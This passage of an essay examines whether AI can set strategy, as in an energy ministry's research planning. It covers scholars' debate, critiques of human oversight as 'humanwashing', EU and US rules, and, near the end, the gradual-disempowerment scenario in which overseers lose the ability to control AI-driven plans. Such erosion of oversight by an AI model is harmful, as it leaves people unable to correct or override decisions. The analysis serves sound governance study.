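However, a chess program gets feedback at the end of each game, while a ministry may wait ten years for it. Without that feedback, a wider search also turns up more candidates that the model overrates. The investors also judged plans rather than results. Csaszar accepts much of this. He argues that AI will learn strategy only if researchers make strategy verifiable, for example with benchmarks that test predictions about product launches. He would keep human oversight where the stakes are high and feedback is weak, which is the case in most research planning.

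In the introduction to the same issue, Csaszar, Lee and colleagues (2026) examine what AI can, could and should do. They mainly argue that AI will enter strategy where its performance is easiest to measure, rather than where the reasoning is deepest. In a ministry, this could pull plans towards goals like publication counts because those are easy to score.

Teppo Felin of the University of Utah thinks AI cannot do strategy. He sees strategy as a causal theory about how to create value that others don't yet see, and argues that models can only recombine patterns in past data. He suggests that if Galileo had consulted a language model trained on the scientific texts of 1633, the answer would have been that the Earth doesn't move around the Sun. He also cites Bonelli (2025), who found that venture capitalists with machine learning tools favoured companies that resembled past successes and were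 less likely to back the unusual ones that became rare, major hits. Gius (2025) found that disagreement among judges was the best predictor of start-up success. Ranking proposals by average score hides such disagreement, because a proposal scored 9, 9, 2 and 2 gets the same average as one scored 5, 6, 5 and 6.

The Galileo example is weaker than it seems because most scholars of the time also rejected his view, so a human panel might have failed the same test. Karim Lakhani of Harvard replies that most strategy recombines existing knowledge, and that the Wright brothers built on 30 years of earlier research and failure. He would compare AI with fallible experts, such as the experienced dentists in one of his laboratory's studies, who missed about half of the problems they were looking for. Felin's absolute claim is also hard to reconcile with Jaffe and Sherburn's test, in which Claude Opus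 5.5 directed AI experiments more efficiently than human experts. His narrower claim, that such tools steer choices towards familiar options, is better supported because Bonelli studied real investments, though the tools in that study were not necessarily language models.

Mari Sako of Oxford sees strategy as a profession, like medicine or law, whose members diagnose a problem, reason about it and treat it. In her view AI could take over much of the diagnosis, but treatment means choosing and carrying out a solution in a particular setting, which draws on know-how that practitioners can't fully put into words. Before any diagnosis, someone also has to frame the problem. "How can we make better batteries?" and "How can we get through winter with less gas?" would lead the energy ministry to different plans, and the second might not involve batteries.

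Sako concedes that models can suggest ways to frame a problem, but she wants people to choose among them. Lakhani cites an experiment at Procter & Gamble in which individuals with AI did as well as two-person teams on innovation tasks, so a model can evidently supply some professional expertise. Sako thinks AI may eventually learn tasks that are hard for it now, but that people should still ask whether they want it to do strategy. Aaron Chatterji of Duke, who was also OpenAI's chief economist when the essays appeared, similarly distinguishes what AI can do from what organisations will let it do. He thinks a person will have to answer for whether a strategy succeeds.

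James Evans of the University of Chicago sees strategy as organised conflict. Good management teams argue about substance without falling out, and they notice weak signals that any one member would miss. Evans and colleagues report that reasoning models also develop a kind of internal debate, with more conflict on harder problems. Commercial systems, however, present one polished answer. In his group's experiments, people who got a single credible recommendation felt confident but were poor at telling true from false new information. They did much better when the AI openly argued for or against their initial view, but felt less confident.

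Csaszar, by contrast, counts it as an advantage that virtual panels can combine viewpoints without friction. For a ministry, Evans's method is worth trying, but it can't replace conflict between departments. Several characters played by one model share many of its errors, and no laboratory is at stake for the model when it generates arguments against solid-state batteries. The method might improve a minister's thinking without revealing which departments would refuse to cooperate. The experiments also tested how well people recognise true information, which is only part of choosing a strategy.

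### How a reviewer can protect the system

Critics worry that Chatterji's accountable person, who is supposed to protect the organisation and the public, can end up protecting the AI system from challenge instead. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies and concludes that they create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. Carnat's *Automation as Delegation of Power* describes a similar danger in courts, where judges could become "mere validators" of a system's recommendations. She also describes "agency laundering", which shifts responsibility from the people who build and use a system to the technology.

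Put together, these criticisms give the following argument:

1. When people question a system, the agency that uses it points to the human who reviews its output.
2. That reviewer often can't provide the protection the agency promises.
3. When an error comes to light, the agency blames the reviewer and keeps the system.
4. The reviewer's presence therefore makes the system harder to challenge.

Organisations use human reviewers to reassure people. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares this practice to greenwashing. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS) warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that both agencies and the people affected may wrongly assume that operators will catch every fault.

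Organisations can have a legal incentive to add a human reviewer. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the Lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London Councils, explains that under British data protection law, human review helps determine whether a decision is "solely automated". People have special rights to contest such decisions, and adding a reviewer can remove those rights. Adding a reviewer generally does not exempt a system from the EU's rules on high-risk AI. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), the European Commission holds that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk".

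Automation bias is common, but reviewers do catch errors, especially experts with time to check. In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) explains that review can fail even when reviewers pay attention, because they often come in only at the end of a chain of earlier choices. Even a careful director can't reconsider candidates that were excluded before she saw the list.

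For the third premise, *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) describes organisations that defended a harmful system and attributed its errors to human operators. JOLT Digest calls such an operator a "liability sponge", who is blamed for ignoring the AI if something goes wrong and for following it if the AI was wrong. South Africa's draft AI policy fits this pattern only partly, because the department suspended officials but the minister also withdrew the document. A human reviewer can therefore deflect blame from a system, but journalists and courts can still find the system at fault.

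The usual reply to the critics is to have a named official sign the plan and publish a reason for each priority, which outsiders can then test. The court case about American grants for preventing teenage pregnancy shows the value of requiring published reasons, because the judge could fault the missing explanation without establishing whether AI had written anything.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes ways to test whether officials use their own judgement. Random audits could identify officials who approve recommendations faster than they could read them. Agencies could also record how often officials override the AI and require written reasons for the most important decisions.

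An official's override rate can indicate whether she is checking a model's recommendations carefully, but only after many decisions. Suppose 3% of the recommendations are wrong and a careful official catches 60% of those, so she overrides 1.8% of all recommendations. She has a 58% chance of overriding none of the first 30, but less than a 3% chance of overriding none of the first 200. A perfect record of agreement is therefore suspicious after 200 recommendations but not after 30. The ministry sorts hundreds of candidates but signs only one plan every few years, so this test can be applied to the sorting but not to the final signature.

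Naming a responsible person also isn't enough to make a plan accountable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a manager who can neither understand nor change a system isn't responsible for it in any useful sense. A model can also write the published reasons for a decision. Carnat cites a study of Chinese judges who made an initial decision, had a language model write reasoning to support it, and then revised that reasoning. The judges still decided, but a reader couldn't tell which of the stated reasons had influenced them. A ministry could ask its director to explain in an open meeting, without notes from a model, why the eleventh candidate lost to the tenth.

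An agency can justify a particular choice by publishing its reasons, but Green also wants agencies to justify using the system at all. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, summarises his proposal as institutional oversight, in which an agency would have to justify and evaluate the system, then submit it to democratic review and approval. For the energy ministry, that could mean a parliamentary debate about whether a model should rank research proposals at all. Carnat (2024), in *Human, all too human*, likewise warns against treating human oversight as a cure-all and wants everyone involved, including developers, to be accountable.

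### What current rules require

Very little of this is compulsory for research planning. The best-known duty of human oversight is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use (DATUREX, *Art. 14 AI Act*). The high-risk category covers AI in regulated products and a list of uses in areas such as recruitment, education, welfare benefits, policing and the courts. Choosing research priorities is not on the list, so a ministry that uses a model to scan papers, draft options or rank technologies is probably outside the duty.

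The answer may change if the model assesses people. Software that scores applicants for a research job or a doctoral place could well count as high-risk, even if a committee makes the decision. Narrow procedural or preparatory tasks are exempt, but PYMNTS reports that regulators intend the exemption to be read narrowly, and that developers who use it must document their reasons and often register the system. Developers also can't avoid the high-risk classification by splitting the work into small steps. Under the Commission's guidelines, LexBlog explains, components count as one system if their combined output materially influences a high-risk decision.

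The oversight duty isn't in force yet, even for the listed uses. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

*The AI Act from the perspective of administrative law* notes that the Act has no chapter on public authorities and doesn't directly address the use of AI in discretionary decisions. Setting research priorities involves such decisions. According to Marchetti (2026), in *European Union*, the Act also applies to the EU's own institutions. The Commission would therefore be in a similar position to a national ministry if it used a model to plan its next research programme.

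The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 gave federal agencies a year to introduce safeguards, including human oversight, for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, so a ranked list of battery technologies would rarely qualify. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) finds that newer American proposals, from the White House's National Policy Framework for AI to state bills, also rely on human review, and doubts that this keeps accountability intact.

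Research funders' rules on AI mostly apply to applicants and reviewers. In December 2023, the US National Science Foundation began encouraging applicants to state whether and how they had used generative AI in a proposal. Like other funders, it also restricts reviewers' use of AI tools. These rules don't cover how funders choose which themes to fund, so a funder could ask applicants to disclose their use of AI without itself disclosing that a model had suggested the theme of the call.

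A ministry can still publish a short account of which models it used at which steps and who approved the result. The drafters of South Africa's AI policy gave no such account.

### Keeping the signature and losing control

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) raises a larger and more speculative worry that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government through many small steps, without a hostile AI or any single breakthrough. Institutions serve people partly because they need people to work, vote and cooperate, and that dependence weakens if AI takes over these roles. Each step can look reasonable, because an organisation that keeps slower human methods may fall behind its rivals.

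An energy ministry might start by using a model to scan the literature. A few years later the model also ranks candidates, and the ministry doesn't replace the analysts who used to do this when they leave. Ministers get used to receiving plans in two weeks, so nobody schedules a workshop. The director still signs every plan, but neither she nor her staff could now write a different one. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) describes how any overseer can lose this ability, because each improvement in AI raises the skill needed to supervise it and removes some of the practice that would build that skill.

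One objection is that people would notice they were losing influence and resist. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Failures can interrupt that progress, as invented references did in South Africa. But invented references are easy to expose, whereas a research portfolio that slowly narrows contains no specific error for journalists to find.

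Sceptics can also point out that ministers have always signed plans they didn't write. Officials and consultants have long chosen the options, so AI may take less control away from the ministry than critics fear. But a minister can question or replace an adviser, and different countries have different advisers. If countries all use similar models, their plans could share the same blind spots.

Perhaps the most serious objection is that the model might choose better. If its priorities led to cheaper batteries and cleaner air, many people would accept having less say. But the ministry could establish that the model chooses better only by comparing its choices with good human ones, so it would have to keep people who can still make them.

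No study seems to have measured this kind of loss in research planning. A ministry could watch for signs of it, though each sign also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| People change fewer of the model's recommendations each year | The recommendations have improved |
| The ministry can't produce a shortlist when the model is unavailable | It is short of staff for other reasons |
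| No recorded objection has changed a priority for several years | The objections were weak |
| Directors approve plans faster than they could read them | Other people checked the important claims |
| Priorities change when the supplier updates the model, but not when a new government takes office | The new version found evidence that the old one missed |

The last sign would be the most telling, because public priorities are supposed to be influenced by elections, not software updates. The ministry can also test for it by giving the old and new versions of the model the same evidence several times, which separates the effect of the update from ordinary variation between runs. If the versions consistently disagree about half of the top ten, and the director would have signed either list without changes, the supplier's update influences the country's battery research more than she does.
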